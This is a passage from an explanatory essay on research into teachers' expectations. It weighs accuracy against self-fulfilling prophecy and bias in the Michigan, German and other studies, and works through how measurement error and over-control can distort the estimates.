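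Sample size also matters because larger studies tend to report smaller effects. Among the naturalistic studies that Jussim tabulates in his book, the correlation between sample size and effect size is −.71. He attributes this to publication bias. Small studies produce erratic results, and journals rarely print the ones close to zero, so the small studies that get published tend to overestimate the effect. A study as large as the 1992 one could detect even a modest effect, so its publication depended less on a chance overestimate.

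However, the Michigan papers should not count as independent confirmations. Madon, Jussim and Eccles (1997), who found stronger effects among low achievers, also studied 98 teachers of sixth-grade mathematics, this time with 1,539 students, almost certainly in the same classrooms. Anything unusual about those districts, or about how the project worded its questions, would have affected both papers.

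Jussim had already published the main conclusion in 1989, so it was not a prediction he made before seeing any data. The Grantome record dates his grant from June 1992 to May 1997 and lists as its third hypothesis that expectations predict achievement more through accuracy than through self-fulfilling prophecy or bias. The larger sample could still have contradicted this hypothesis, but it did not.

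### Why do expectations predict grades better than tests?

The difference between tests and grades is the most informative result in the 1992 study. For grades, 35 to 55% of the correlation remained, compared with 20% for tests.

Jussim reads a gap of this kind as perceptual bias. On that reading, if the raw correlation were the same for both outcomes, say .6, the connection between expectations and grades would divide like this:

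- accuracy: 45 to 65%
- self-fulfilling prophecy: 20%
- perceptual bias: 15 to 35%

The raw correlations may differ, which would change the result. If ratings correlated with test scores at .5 and with grades at .7, self-fulfilling prophecy would account for only about 14% of the connection with grades, and bias for 21 to 41%. Under either assumption, bias could easily be larger than self-fulfilling prophecy. Expectations may affect report cards more through generous or harsh marking than through changes in the students themselves, which is the effect that made Pygmalion famous.

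But some of the extra is probably not bias, because the same teacher gives both the October rating and the June grade and values the same things each time. Suppose a teacher cares a great deal about students showing their working, and Nora always does. The teacher rates her highly in October and gives her a high grade in June, but Nora's score on a multiple-choice test, which gives no credit for working, is unremarkable. The teacher valued the same real quality twice, without the October opinion distorting the June grade. A regression can't distinguish this case from one in which the teacher marks Nora generously because she decided in October that Nora was clever.

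Comparing the three kinds of rating could help separate bias from accuracy. Many grades include credit for effort, so an accurate rating of effort should predict grades better than it predicts test scores, even when the teacher is perfectly fair. But few teachers would openly give a higher mark for talent that didn't show in the work. If talent ratings predict grades much more strongly than they predict test scores after controlling for earlier achievement, bias becomes a better explanation. A single percentage for all three ratings hides this difference between effort and talent.

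Whatever its cause, the extra in the grades can affect later teachers' judgments, because grades go into the student's file and the next teacher reads them. Teachers base their expectations largely on earlier grades, so one teacher's bias can shape the next teacher's expectations. The second teacher then looks accurate because her rating agrees with the record. Controlling for test scores as well as grades limits this problem, but in a study that relied on earlier grades alone, some of what the researchers called accuracy would be agreement between two teachers, one of whom had influenced the other.

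### A "weak constructivist" position

Jussim and Eccles said their results supported a "weak constructivist" view. Constructivism is the idea, common in social psychology since Merton, that people's beliefs about one another help create the social reality they appear to describe. In its strong form, teachers' expectations strongly influence who succeeds at school. In its weak form, their influence is modest, and people's beliefs usually reflect what was already true. The subtitle of the 1992 paper, *Construction and Reflection of Student Achievement*, refers to both processes.

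Holding earlier achievement and motivation fixed made the path coefficients for tests four fifths smaller than the raw correlations. The coefficients should have stayed close to the raw correlations if expectations were mostly creating achievement, and fallen to zero if expectations had no effect and the controls captured everything relevant that teachers knew. The result is much nearer to the second prediction, so "weak" seems a fair description of the effect on test scores in these classrooms.

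Accuracy explains grades less well. Between a third and a half of the link between expectations and grades remains after the controls, so a constructivist could reasonably say that teachers are creating a good part of what they see. Jussim and Eccles can answer that much of this is a change in the teacher's judgment, not in how much mathematics the student knows. That distinction may not help a student trying to get into an advanced class, because the school will look at the grade.

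A strong constructivist could also reply that the model treats everything students brought into sixth grade as a reality that the new teacher's expectations merely reflect. Those students had already spent years with other teachers, and if each of them had a small influence, they had helped create some of the differences that the sixth-grade teacher accurately noticed in October. This would not make the Michigan analysis wrong, because it estimates only what one teacher adds in one year. Whether small effects build up over several years is a separate question, which Jussim made the fourth phase of his plan.

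## Do other classrooms show the same pattern?

The Michigan results come from one project that covered one subject in the suburbs and towns around one American city. The broadest check on them is Jussim's own table of naturalistic studies, where the mean effect is .17, or .07 when larger studies are given more weight. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects (the correlation between sample size and effect size is −.71), and which mean to believe depends on why.

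### Why do larger studies find smaller effects?

Jussim's answer is publication bias, and a calculation shows how much difference it could make. It assumes that the true path coefficient is .07 in every classroom, the regression explains 60% of the variation in June scores, and the controls explain half the variation in teachers' ratings. Estimates from studies of 100 students would then scatter widely around .07 and would need to reach about .18 to be significant. Roughly one study in eight would find a significant effect, and the average effect in those studies would be .22. In studies of 2,000 students, an estimate would need to reach only .04. More than nine in ten would do so, with an average of .07. If journals published only significant results, the published effects would be three times as large in the small studies, even though teachers had the same influence in every classroom.

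Real journals are less strict, since Jussim's table includes effects of zero. Large studies may also measure expectations more crudely. A researcher with 100 students can ask teachers a dozen questions about each of them, while a survey of thousands may include only one, and a cruder measure would tend to give a smaller coefficient. The weighted mean also depends heavily on the biggest studies, because one study of 10,000 students counts as much as 100 studies of 100. So .17 is probably too high, but .07 could be too low.

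For a raw correlation of .5, accuracy would account for 66% of it using the simple mean and 86% using the weighted mean. If Jussim is right about publication bias, the published studies make teachers look less accurate than they are.

Later researchers often cite effects of .10 to .20 as the established finding. These citations aren't independent support for Jussim. Gentrup and colleagues, for example, take the range from a 2009 chapter he co-wrote.

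Many studies of teacher expectations can't help answer this question because they didn't account for what the students were actually like. Gentrup and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Wang, Rubie-Davies and Meissel that found this problem in about 40% of the studies from the previous 30 years.

Other studies measured expectations only after teachers had months to influence their students. Gentrup and colleagues count Hinnant and colleagues' 2009 study of the early grades among these, along with several more recent studies.

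### Physical education

*The Influence of Teacher Expectations on Students Achievement in Physical Education Classes* (Trouilloud et al., 2002) tested Jussim's three explanations with 173 students and seven teachers. The teachers' expectations strongly predicted achievement, mainly because they were accurate, and had only weak self-fulfilling effects. The study found no sign that expectations biased the teachers' judgments.

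The result on accuracy is useful because physical education is so different from mathematics. The absence of bias is less convincing because, under the assumptions used above, a coefficient would have to reach about .13 to be significant with 173 students. Seven teachers are also too few to represent the profession. Bias may also be rarer in physical education, where everyone can see how far a student jumps, than in the mathematics grades that Jussim and Eccles studied.

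Trouilloud and colleagues also found that teachers' expectations affected students' performance partly through students' belief in their own ability. A teacher who thinks well of a student may make the student more confident, which then improves the student's performance. Researchers who control for this confidence after the teacher has already changed it therefore remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

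### First-graders in Germany

Gentrup and colleagues studied 1,026 first-graders in 64 classes in North Rhine-Westphalia. The children had only just started school, so their teachers had no earlier marks to follow. More than a third came from immigrant families. Between the third and seventh weeks of the 2013/14 school year, the researchers gave teachers questionnaires about how well they expected each child to be doing by the end of the year, compared with classmates. The children took tests of language, mathematics, reasoning and working memory in the autumn, and further language and mathematics tests in May or June.

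Achievement, cognitive ability and motivation explained about 35% of the variation in expectations, just below the range in the Michigan research. Gentrup and colleagues call the other 65% inaccuracy, but accept that some of it may be measurement error or real differences between children that their tests missed. The question they asked teachers probably added to this apparent inaccuracy. A child with average skills for a strong class may be well above average across all 64 classes, so a teacher could answer correctly and still seem to underrate the child.

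The researchers then used this inaccuracy to predict the end-of-year scores, controlling for the children's starting point and family background. Children whom teachers overrated by one standard deviation of the inaccuracy scored .21 standard deviations higher in reading and .09 in mathematics.

These two figures need converting to be comparable with Michigan's, because the Michigan coefficients use the standard deviation of the whole rating, which is larger than that of the inaccurate part. The converted coefficients are about .26 and .11. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

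| | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in expectations explained by achievement, ability and motivation | 34% | 37% |
| Variation in end-of-year scores explained by all controls | 26% | 57% |
| Path coefficient of the expectation | .26 | .11 |
| Highest possible raw correlation | about .47 | about .6 |
| Highest possible accuracy share | about 45% | about 80% |

The ceilings on the raw correlation depend on how well the controls predict both expectations and end-of-year scores. In reading, the multiple correlation is about .6 for expectations and about .5 for scores, so the controls can contribute at most about .31 to the raw correlation (calculated before rounding). The part of the expectation that the controls don't predict adds another .16, which makes the ceiling .47.

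In mathematics, the German result is very close to the Michigan one, although the German children were five years younger and in a different school system. In reading, however, the path coefficient is more than half of even the highest possible raw correlation, so by the usual subtraction, accuracy accounts for less than half of the link, contrary to Jussim's general claim.

It doesn't follow that false beliefs produced the larger part. The path coefficient of .26 covers the whole expectation, including the part that matched what the children could already do. If the raw correlation was at its ceiling, it divides roughly like this:

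- accuracy: .21
- influence of the part of the expectation that matched the child's measured starting point: .10
- influence of the part that did not match: .16

The .10 would be a sustaining effect, because those expectations were true from the start. Only the .16, about a third of the total, could be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

Even that may be too much, because the autumn tests were a poor guide to how well children would read by summer. Most of the children couldn't read yet. Their average reading score rose from 23 in the autumn to 107 at the end of the year, and the autumn score had a weight of only .03 in predicting the later one. A teacher who noticed in the fifth week that a boy was picking up letters quickly would have known something the tests didn't measure.

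Gentrup and colleagues doubt that teachers could have learned much about individual children so early. They suggest that teachers have more influence on reading because most children start it from scratch, whereas many can already count and add, and because judging language leaves more room for interpretation than judging sums. These explanations could all be true. The reading coefficient is best taken as an upper limit on the teachers' influence, and the mathematics coefficient as a better estimate, because the controls explain more than twice as much of the later scores in mathematics as in reading.

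The reading difference was large for the children whom teachers misjudged most. Children underrated by more than one standard deviation finished the year 16 points (.42 of a standard deviation) behind similar classmates whom teachers judged accurately. Those overrated by as much finished nine points ahead. In mathematics, overrated children finished one point ahead, and underrated children did not differ reliably from the rest.

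The researchers controlled for the children's motivation, but they asked about it in the middle of the year, when teachers had already had months to encourage or discourage the children. This control may therefore have hidden some of the teachers' influence.

#### What the teachers did differently

If expectations influence children, teachers must be treating overrated and underrated children differently. Gentrup and colleagues filmed two to four lessons in each of 19 classes, with 354 children in total, and coded the feedback teachers gave to individual children. Compared with underrated children who had the same test scores, overrated children received somewhat more feedback on their work and less on their behaviour, and more of the feedback on their work was positive.

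These differences did not account for the gap in achievement. When the researchers added each kind of feedback to the regression, the coefficient for the teachers' inaccuracy hardly changed. Teachers may influence children in ways that the coders didn't record, such as the difficulty of the tasks they set, and a few lessons are a small sample of a year. But the result would have looked the same if the teachers had simply known more about the children than the tests measured.

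### How closely do teachers' judgments match test scores?

Many more studies cover only one part of the pattern, the correlation between what teachers think of students and how those students score on tests. In 1989, Hoge and Coladarci reviewed 16 such studies and found a median correlation of .66. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found an average of .63 across 75 later studies.

Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, combined both collections with 26 studies from 2009 to 2018 and a handful from a different research tradition, for a total of 122 studies and almost 86,000 students. Weighting studies by the number of students, she found an average correlation of .58. Unreliable tests and ratings make correlations look weaker than they are, and her correction for this raised the average to .65.

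Most of Kaufmann's studies come from the earlier reviews, so her overall average is not an independent check on them. The 26 newer studies, which averaged .59, are a fairer check. Kaufmann also found no sign of publication bias, while Jussim suspects a good deal of it in studies of teachers' influence on students. The evidence that teachers judge students well therefore seems more reliable than the evidence on how much they influence students.

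The correlations behind these averages vary widely. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, a paper on early childhood teachers, reports that they ranged from .28 to .92 in Hoge and Coladarci's review and from −.03 to .84 in Südkamp and colleagues'. Sampling and measurement error together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between the studies in Kaufmann's set. Teachers judged language and mathematics equally well, so the school subject didn't explain the rest, and neither did the proportion of girls. Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers were more accurate when they knew which test researchers would compare their judgments with, and when they had to make a specific judgment instead of a general one.

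Teachers are noticeably worse at judging intelligence than achievement. *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students’ Inclusion?* cites a meta-analysis of 33 studies with an average correlation of .43 between teachers' assessments of cognitive ability and students' test results. Teachers have to infer ability from the achievement they see every day.

#### From judging the present to predicting June

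These meta-analyses measure impression accuracy, so calculating an accuracy share also requires the naturalistic studies. In the table, predictive accuracy is Kaufmann's .58 multiplied by one of two possible weights for prior achievement, and the path coefficient is one of Jussim's two means. As in the earlier examples, a weight of about .65 represents stable achievement and .30 represents rankings that change a lot during the year.

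| Weight of prior achievement | Predictive accuracy | Share if the path coefficient is .07 | Share if the path coefficient is .17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .65 | .38 | 84% | 69% |
| .30 | .17 | 71% | 51% |

When achievement is stable, the range for accuracy's share includes both Jussim's upper figure of three quarters and the Michigan result of about 80% for tests. That share can fall to about half when achievement is unstable, even though teachers judge their students just as well. The German reading scores resemble the unstable case, except that the path coefficient was even higher.

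One weakness of this calculation is that many judgment studies include judgments made after the start of the school year. If teachers had already influenced some of the students they were judging, .58 overstates how much they knew apart from that influence.

### Where is the remaining influence larger?

The German first-graders fit a broader pattern. Jussim reports that self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger in first, second and seventh grade. He thinks being in an unfamiliar situation matters more than age, because in many of the studies the seventh-graders had just moved to junior high.

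The Dutch evidence supports him. In a 2010 study that Gentrup and colleagues describe, de Boer and colleagues followed students for five years after they entered secondary school. The effects of teachers' expectations were strongest in the first year, fell somewhat in the second and then stayed level. The students were getting older throughout, so age alone can't easily explain why the decline stopped. When students change schools, their new teachers also know less about them, which makes false expectations more likely.

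Lockheed and Morgan (1979), in *A Causal Model of Teachers' Expectations in Elementary Classrooms*, found much less support for the accuracy explanation. In 93 racially integrated second- and fifth-grade classrooms across California, they found that teachers' expectations had strong effects on gains in reading and mathematics, after allowing for six student characteristics. Students' expectations of themselves also had strong effects.

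Lockheed and Morgan found that students' current achievement affected teachers' expectations in fifth grade but not in second grade, where characteristics that children are born into mattered more. The second-grade result is nearly the reverse of Michigan's, where ratings followed achievement and demographics added little. The children's age may explain this, since second-graders have a short academic record. Lockheed and Morgan's analysis was also more ambitious, because it estimated the effect of expectations on achievement and of achievement on expectations at the same time. This requires extra assumptions to separate the two effects, and the results can change a good deal if those assumptions are wrong.

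*Exploring Longitudinal Changes in Teacher Expectancy Effects on Children's Mathematics Achievement* conflicts with the evidence that the effect is strongest in the early grades. It covers a large, nationally representative sample at five points between kindergarten and eighth grade, and it found that the link between mathematics teachers' expectations and later achievement grew as the children got older. Its new method of computing expectations may account for some of the difference, but the conflict is serious because the sample is far more representative than most. For now, the claim that new situations strengthen the effect has better support than the claim that young children are more susceptible.

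The remaining influence may also vary by family background and race. *The Role of Teachers' Expectations in the Association between Children's SES*, a kindergarten study, cites earlier findings of stronger effects among African American children.

#### Do some teachers have far more influence than others?

Christine Rubie-Davies and John Hattie, education researchers in Auckland and Melbourne, think averages like Jussim's overlook differences between teachers. In *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*, they argue that researchers have nearly always pooled all the teachers in a study, although some teachers probably influence students much more than others. For example, if one teacher in five had a path coefficient of .50 and the other four had coefficients of zero, the average would be .10, and a study that reported only the average would suggest that expectations had little effect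 in any classroom.

Hattie found a higher average effect than Jussim did. Across nine meta-analyses, the mean was *d* = 0.58, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a correlation of about .28, well above the naturalistic range of .10 to .20. But Hattie's average doesn't necessarily measure influence. Because so many studies in this field lack controls for student characteristics, a broad average could easily include some of the teachers' accuracy.

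Their main evidence comes from three research programmes that compared contrasting kinds of teacher, one of them led by Rubie-Davies herself:

- Elisha Babad compared teachers who accepted stereotypes about students with teachers who did not (average difference *d* = 0.92).
- Rhona Weinstein compared teachers who treated high and low achievers very differently with teachers who treated them much alike (0.85).
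- Rubie-Davies compared teachers who expected large gains from the whole class with teachers who expected small ones (0.87).

These are big differences, but they don't measure the same thing as a path coefficient. The researchers chose teachers with contrasting beliefs, so the gaps are larger than they would be between two typical teachers. Teachers who expected a lot of the whole class also spent more time teaching, explained concepts more carefully and asked everyone harder questions, and their students might have learned more for those reasons, whatever the teachers believed. Rubie-Davies and Hattie would answer that these teachers teach that way because of their beliefs. That is possible, but comparing teachers who already differ can't establish it.

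Their results and Michigan's could both be right. If a teacher expects more of everyone and the whole class learns more, the students' ranking may not change. A study that compares students with similar records but different ratings would find little influence within that class, even though the teacher's expectations had helped everyone in it. The small coefficients are therefore good evidence about the effect of a teacher thinking more of Nora than of Daniel, but much weaker evidence about how much it matters which teacher they have.

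### Which classrooms are missing?

Most of this research is about reading and arithmetic. Of the 122 studies in Kaufmann's set, 120 covered language, mathematics or both, and the other two covered other subjects. Among studies of influence, the physical education study is a rare exception. There is hardly any evidence specific to science, history or art.

Gentrup and colleagues say most of the research on influence is American, with a few studies from Europe, mainly Germany and the Netherlands. They mention a study of elementary schools in Taiwan, but its outcome was students' self-concept, and the researchers did not control for actual achievement. Kaufmann found that earlier studies of teachers' judgments came mostly from the United States and more recent ones mainly from Europe.

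This leaves out most of the world's schoolchildren. The German classes had about 16 participants each, and the teachers had time to fill in a questionnaire about each one. A teacher with 60 first-graders would know each child less well, so her expectations would probably be less accurate. She might also have too little time with each child for her expectations to have much effect, so the accuracy share could rise or fall.

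The first years of school are also thinly covered, since most studies of influence begin in the later primary grades or in secondary school.

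## What can make the split wrong or misleading?

In the worked example, the teacher's rating had a path coefficient of .147 after controlling for prior achievement, and accuracy accounted for about 75% of the raw correlation of .60. These figures are right only if the regression includes everything that affects both ratings and June scores, the measurements are exact, and the controls describe students as they were before the teacher could influence them. No real study meets all these conditions, and the estimate of the teacher's influence can be too high or too low depending on which ones fail.

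### Knowledge that the records leave out

By October a teacher has watched her students for several weeks and may know things that aren't in the school's files, such as that one student's parents have just separated or that another asks for harder problems. If this knowledge helps her predict June scores, the regression counts the added accuracy as influence.

A little of this knowledge can produce the whole coefficient. Suppose that teachers' expectations have no effect, but that teachers know something about their students that is unrelated to prior achievement and correlates at .25 with their ratings and at .30 with June scores. This adds .25 × .30, or .075, to the raw correlation. Prior achievement alone would produce a correlation of .525, so the total is .60, as in the worked example. A researcher would then calculate a path coefficient of .147 even though the expectations had no effect.

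Among students with identical records, the hidden knowledge would have to explain about 12% of the variation in ratings and 21% of the variation in June scores. That is a lot for a single fact about a student to explain, but not for everything a teacher notices in a month of lessons.

Jussim writes that controlling for past achievement, demographics, self-concept and motivation can eliminate "many" of the explanations in which a third variable causes both the expectation and the result. It may not eliminate all of them, because each control removes only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it captures. This is probably why the coefficient in Fischbach and colleagues' study fell so far once they added school grades.

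The regression could instead make expectations look less influential than they were if teachers' extra information misled them. For example, teachers might give higher ratings to quiet students who then learned less than their records suggested. But teachers have reason to look for signs that a student will do well, so leaving out what they know more often makes influence look too large and accuracy too small.

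### Error in the test of prior achievement

A test score is partly luck. Nora may have had a cold on test day, and Daniel may have guessed three answers correctly. A test's reliability is the proportion of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between students. At a reliability of .90, 10% of the variation is noise.

Suppose Nora and Daniel both scored 110 last year, but Nora was unlucky and Daniel was lucky. Within a few weeks, their new teacher sees that Nora is better at math and rates her higher, and in June Nora scores higher. Because the regression uses their equal scores from last year as the starting point, it attributes part of Nora's lead to an effect of the teacher's opinion.

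*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how controlling for an unreliable measure can mislead. It simulates 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, left a correlation of .33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, ice cream sales appeared to be related to drowning even after controlling for these ratings.

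In a classroom study, the student's real level of achievement corresponds to the temperature, and last year's test corresponds to the ratings of how hot it felt. The tests are much better than those heat ratings, but even a good test can be too noisy. If the prior test has a reliability of .90, its correlations with ratings and June scores are both too low, and dividing each by the square root of .90 corrects them:

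- between the rating and real prior achievement: .70 / .949 = .738
- between real prior achievement and the June score: .75 / .949 = .791

The product of these two correlations is .583, so prior achievement now accounts for nearly all of the .60. The path coefficient is (.60 − .583) / (1 − .738²), or about .04, and the accuracy share rises to 94%. At a reliability of .875, the coefficient would be zero.

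This correction assumes that the teacher's rating depends on Nora's real achievement and not on the luck in her test score. But many teachers have read last year's scores, so some of that luck affects their ratings. If a teacher knew nothing about her students except their scores, her ratings would add no information to the regression, and the original .147 would need no correction. With a reliability of .90, the right figure would therefore usually lie between .04 and .147. The more a teacher has learned from watching her students, the closer it should be to .04.

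#### Larger samples don't help

Westfall and Yarkoni found that a larger study is more likely to report a false effect of this kind. In one of their cases, the control correlates at .3 with both the predictor and the outcome, and the control and the predictor each have a reliability of .8, a level psychologists conventionally accept. With 3,000 people, researchers would find a significant effect that doesn't exist 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In the classroom example, the corresponding correlations are .70 and .75, so far more of the control's contribution can be wrongly attributed to the predictor.

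A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't remove the bias caused by an unreliable prior test. Suppose expectations have no true influence and the prior test has a reliability of .875. Studies of any size would then find, on average, a coefficient of .147. With 100 students, the standard error would be about .09, and a careful researcher might attribute the result to chance. With 1,731 students, as in the 1992 Michigan study, the standard error would be about .02, and the same false effect would look conclusive.

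#### Motivation is harder to measure than achievement

The Michigan researchers also controlled for motivation and self-concept, which they had to infer from questionnaires. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) examine this situation with an imaginary study of whether going to college raises people's income. Motivation affects both college attendance and income, and the study measures it with 100 questions. Its researchers could add up the answers, use a statistical model that gives more weight to the more revealing questions, or put all 100 answers into the regression separately. Perrett and Kanopka argue that none of these methods fully removes the effect of motivation, because the answers are consequences of motivation and don't measure it exactly.

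Their solution is to use a single model to estimate motivation, its effect on who goes to college, and the effects of motivation and college on income. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which also allow for measurement error, but warn that these often need surprisingly large samples. If a study has already used such a model properly, it needs no further correction for measurement error.

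#### An example from Dutch schools

Measurement error has had a large effect on at least one estimate of how teachers judge students. In the Netherlands, teachers recommend students for different tracks of secondary school, and they recommend higher tracks for children from better-off families than for other children with the same test scores. Many people take this gap as evidence of bias. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) used administrative data to show that noise in the tests accounted for 35 to 43% of it, even though the tests were reliable by the usual standards.

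Suppose children from richer families average 105 on a test, children from poorer families average 95, and the test has a reliability of .90 within each group. If one child from each group scores 100, the richer child was probably a little unlucky and the poorer child a little lucky, so the best estimates of their real levels are 100.5 and 99.5. A teacher who judged both children perfectly would still rate the richer child slightly higher, and a researcher who trusted the scores would call the teacher biased.

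Noise in the controls may also explain part of the small weights for students' backgrounds in Michigan, where those weights involved groups that really differed in achievement. Noise doesn't fully explain the Dutch teachers' gap, since more than half of it remained after the correction.

### Error in the teacher's rating

Teachers' ratings are noisy as well. A teacher rating 25 students may circle a 4 for Nora on Monday when she would have circled a 5 on Tuesday. The slip can't affect what Nora learns, because the teacher acts on her opinion of Nora, not on the number she circled. Slips like this in the ratings make teachers' opinions look less influential than they are.

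If the rating has a reliability of .80, the correction divides its correlations by the square root of .80. Its correlation with prior achievement rises from .70 to .783, and with June scores from .60 to .671. The path coefficient rises from .147 to .22, and the accuracy share falls to 68%. On the imaginary test, students with identical records would differ by 3.2 points for each standard deviation in what the teacher really thinks of them, up from 2.2 before the correction. If the reliability were only .70, the coefficient would be .30 and the accuracy share 58%.

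This error is likely to be larger when researchers ask teachers one question about each student than when they ask several. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that if a six-question scale has a reliability of .80, each question alone has a reliability of about .40. That figure is for psychological questionnaires in general, and a teacher's judgment of a student's performance in mathematics is probably more reliable than an answer to one item on a personality test. Still, a large survey with a single question per student could miss a good deal of influence.

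### Trafimow and Raut's case for correcting effect sizes

Jussim's case depends on comparing a large effect size for the accuracy of expectations with a small one for their influence. In a 2017 commentary on his work, Trafimow and Raut object that any argument based on effect sizes must first correct them for unreliable measurement, and they give a formula for doing so.

The classical correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the rating has a reliability of .80 and the June test one of .90, a raw correlation of .60 becomes .60 / √.72, or .71. The correction can only make a correlation larger, so applying it to the correlation between teachers' judgments and students' test scores makes teachers look more accurate.

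Path coefficients are less predictable because each one depends on several correlations. Researchers have to correct all the correlations and then solve the equations again. The table shows the results for the worked example.

| Reliability of prior test | Reliability of rating | Raw correlation | Path coefficient | Accuracy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | .60 | .147 | 75% |
| .90 | 1.00 | .60 | .037 | 94% |
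| 1.00 | .80 | .67 | .216 | 68% |
| .95 | .80 | .67 | .149 | 78% |
| .90 | .80 | .67 | .058 | 91% |

Error in the prior test affects the coefficient more than error in the rating does, even when the rating has twice as much. If the prior test has a reliability of .90 and the rating .80, the corrected coefficient is well under half of the uncorrected one. If the prior test's reliability is .95 instead, the effects of the two errors almost cancel, so the correction barely changes the coefficient. Error in the June test would not change the accuracy share, because it shrinks the raw correlation and the path coefficient in the same proportion.

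Trafimow and Raut are therefore right that uncorrected effect sizes can't settle the argument. But correcting them doesn't obviously favour Jussim's critics. In this example, accuracy explains most of the correlation in every row, and its share falls below the original 75% only when the prior test is nearly perfect.

#### Effect sizes also depend on who is in the study

Trafimow and Raut also argue that effect sizes often result from how researchers designed a study and are weak evidence of what matters in the real world. Their argument is about experiments, but the accuracy share has a similar weakness.

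The split depends on how much students differ in prior achievement. Suppose the worked example describes an ordinary school, and a researcher repeats the study at a selective school where prior achievement varies only half as much. Teachers there form their opinions in the same way, and those opinions have the same effect in points. Prior achievement now explains less, so the raw correlation falls from .60 to .34, while the path coefficient barely changes, from .147 to .154. The accuracy share therefore drops from 75% to 55%.

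Nothing about the teachers has changed, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the two percentages that teachers at the selective school were worse judges or had more power over their students. Studies with different kinds of students can therefore report different accuracy shares even if teachers behave the same way in all of them.

### Controls that come too late

The errors described so far come from controlling for too little, but researchers can also control for too much by holding fixed something the teacher has already changed. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for variables that come after the supposed cause "almost always a bad idea".

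Suppose a researcher measures students' confidence in January and adds it to the regression. If a rating one standard deviation higher raises confidence by .30 of a standard deviation, and confidence has a weight of .20 in predicting June scores, then .06 (.30 × .20) of the expectation's influence passes through confidence. Controlling for confidence lowers the path coefficient from .147 to .087. The accuracy share then rises from 75% to about 85%, although the teacher's influence has not changed, because the researcher has counted two fifths of that influence as accuracy.

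The same can happen with achievement itself. If researchers give the "prior" test in the sixth week of term, the scores already include any influence from the first five weeks. If influence built up evenly over a 40-week year, this would hide only about an eighth of it, but it could hide more if first impressions matter most.

Over-control usually makes influence look too small, but this isn't guaranteed. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) discusses earlier warnings that holding an intermediate step fixed can also create a misleading correlation, known as collider bias. For example, a student's confidence might come partly from the teacher and partly from parents' help with homework, and nobody has measured that help. If two students are equally confident in January, but the teacher thinks highly of the first and poorly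 of the second, the second probably gets his confidence from home. The help he gets there will also raise his June score, so comparing him with the first student makes a low expectation look less harmful than it was.

If his parents had instead made him confident by doing his homework for him, he would learn less, and the same comparison would overstate the harm done by the low expectation. Whether the comparison overstates or understates the harm depends on the unmeasured cause.

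Leaving confidence out of the regression doesn't solve the problem, because students already differ in confidence in September and teachers notice these differences. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines this dilemma for studies that compare how groups change over time. Researchers can justify including a variable that the treatment may have changed only if the treatment didn't really change it, and can justify dropping it only if it has no bearing on how people would have developed without the treatment. Confidence in January fails both conditions, because teachers can change it and it would affect achievement whatever they expected.

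Researchers can avoid the dilemma by measuring confidence before the student meets the teacher, but the answers may then be out of date, as they would have been for the Michigan students who were moving to junior high.

Researchers can also over-control when students drop out of the study. The textbook's example is estimating how education affects wages using only people with jobs, when education also affects who has a job. A teacher who expects little of Daniel might have him moved to a lower mathematics class. If the study includes only students who stay with the same teacher until June, it leaves out the student her opinion affected most and makes her influence look smaller. This was probably a minor problem in Michigan, where most of the students who left the study had moved away.

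### Can an accurate expectation have an effect?

Even with perfect measurements and the right controls, the word "accurate" could mislead, because a teacher acts on her correct opinions as well as her mistaken ones.

If Daniel really is behind in mathematics and his teacher gives him easier problems because of it, she may be part of the reason he is still behind in June. This is the sustaining effect, which the education researchers Harris Cooper and Thomas Good described.

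The worked example gives an idea of its size. The equation that splits the correlation between ratings and June scores also works for the correlation of .75 between prior achievement and June scores:

r(P,Y) = b(P) + r(E,P) × b(E) = .647 + .70 × .147 = .75

The last term is about .10. If the path coefficient is a real effect, that much of the .75 arises because teachers expect more from students who have done well before, and those expectations help the students keep doing well.

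A student who starts one standard deviation above average should finish 11.25 points above average on the imaginary June test. If her teacher expected no more of her than of an average student, the model predicts she would finish only 9.7 points above. The teacher's accurate expectation therefore adds about 1.5 points to her score, and an accurate low expectation takes about 1.5 points from a student who starts one standard deviation below average. These two students should finish 22.5 points apart, and about three of those points come from teachers expecting what the students' records predict.

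This also changes how much of the raw correlation could be self-fulfilling prophecy. Prior achievement explains 49% of the variation in ratings, so 49% of the path coefficient, or .07, comes from the part of the expectation that matched the record. The raw correlation of .60 then divides into:

- accuracy: .45
- sustaining effect: .07
- influence of the part of the expectation that did not match the record: .075

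Only the last part could come from false expectations, so self-fulfilling prophecy could explain at most an eighth of the correlation in this example, although the usual subtraction assigns it a quarter. Teachers' influence still explains the full quarter, but about half of that influence keeps students where they already were, which can matter a great deal to a student who was behind.

The estimate of the sustaining effect is the less secure of the two, because it assumes that a teacher's correct opinions affect students as much as her incorrect ones. The regression can't test this assumption, because it estimates the effect of expectations entirely from students whose ratings differed from what their records predicted. Easier problems may waste the time of a capable student whom the teacher has underrated, but be what Daniel needs to catch up. In that case, accurate low expectations would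 help him, and the .10 would be too high or even have the wrong sign. But schools may act more decisively when everyone agrees that a student is weak, for instance by placing him in a lower track, and then the .10 would be too low.

Measurement error affects this figure as well. If the prior test has a reliability of .90 and the rating is exact, the path coefficient of .04 means that only about .03 of the link between prior and later achievement passes through the expectation.

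### Did earlier prophecies create the differences that teachers see?

A strong constructivist could accept every number so far and still object to labeling most of the correlation "accuracy", because earlier teachers may have created some of the differences between students. Nora may have arrived in sixth grade as a strong student because her first-grade teacher mistakenly thought she was one and gave her harder books, which helped her become one. Similarly, a society that expects little of poor children may give them worse schools, and their teachers will then accurately observe that they have learned less.

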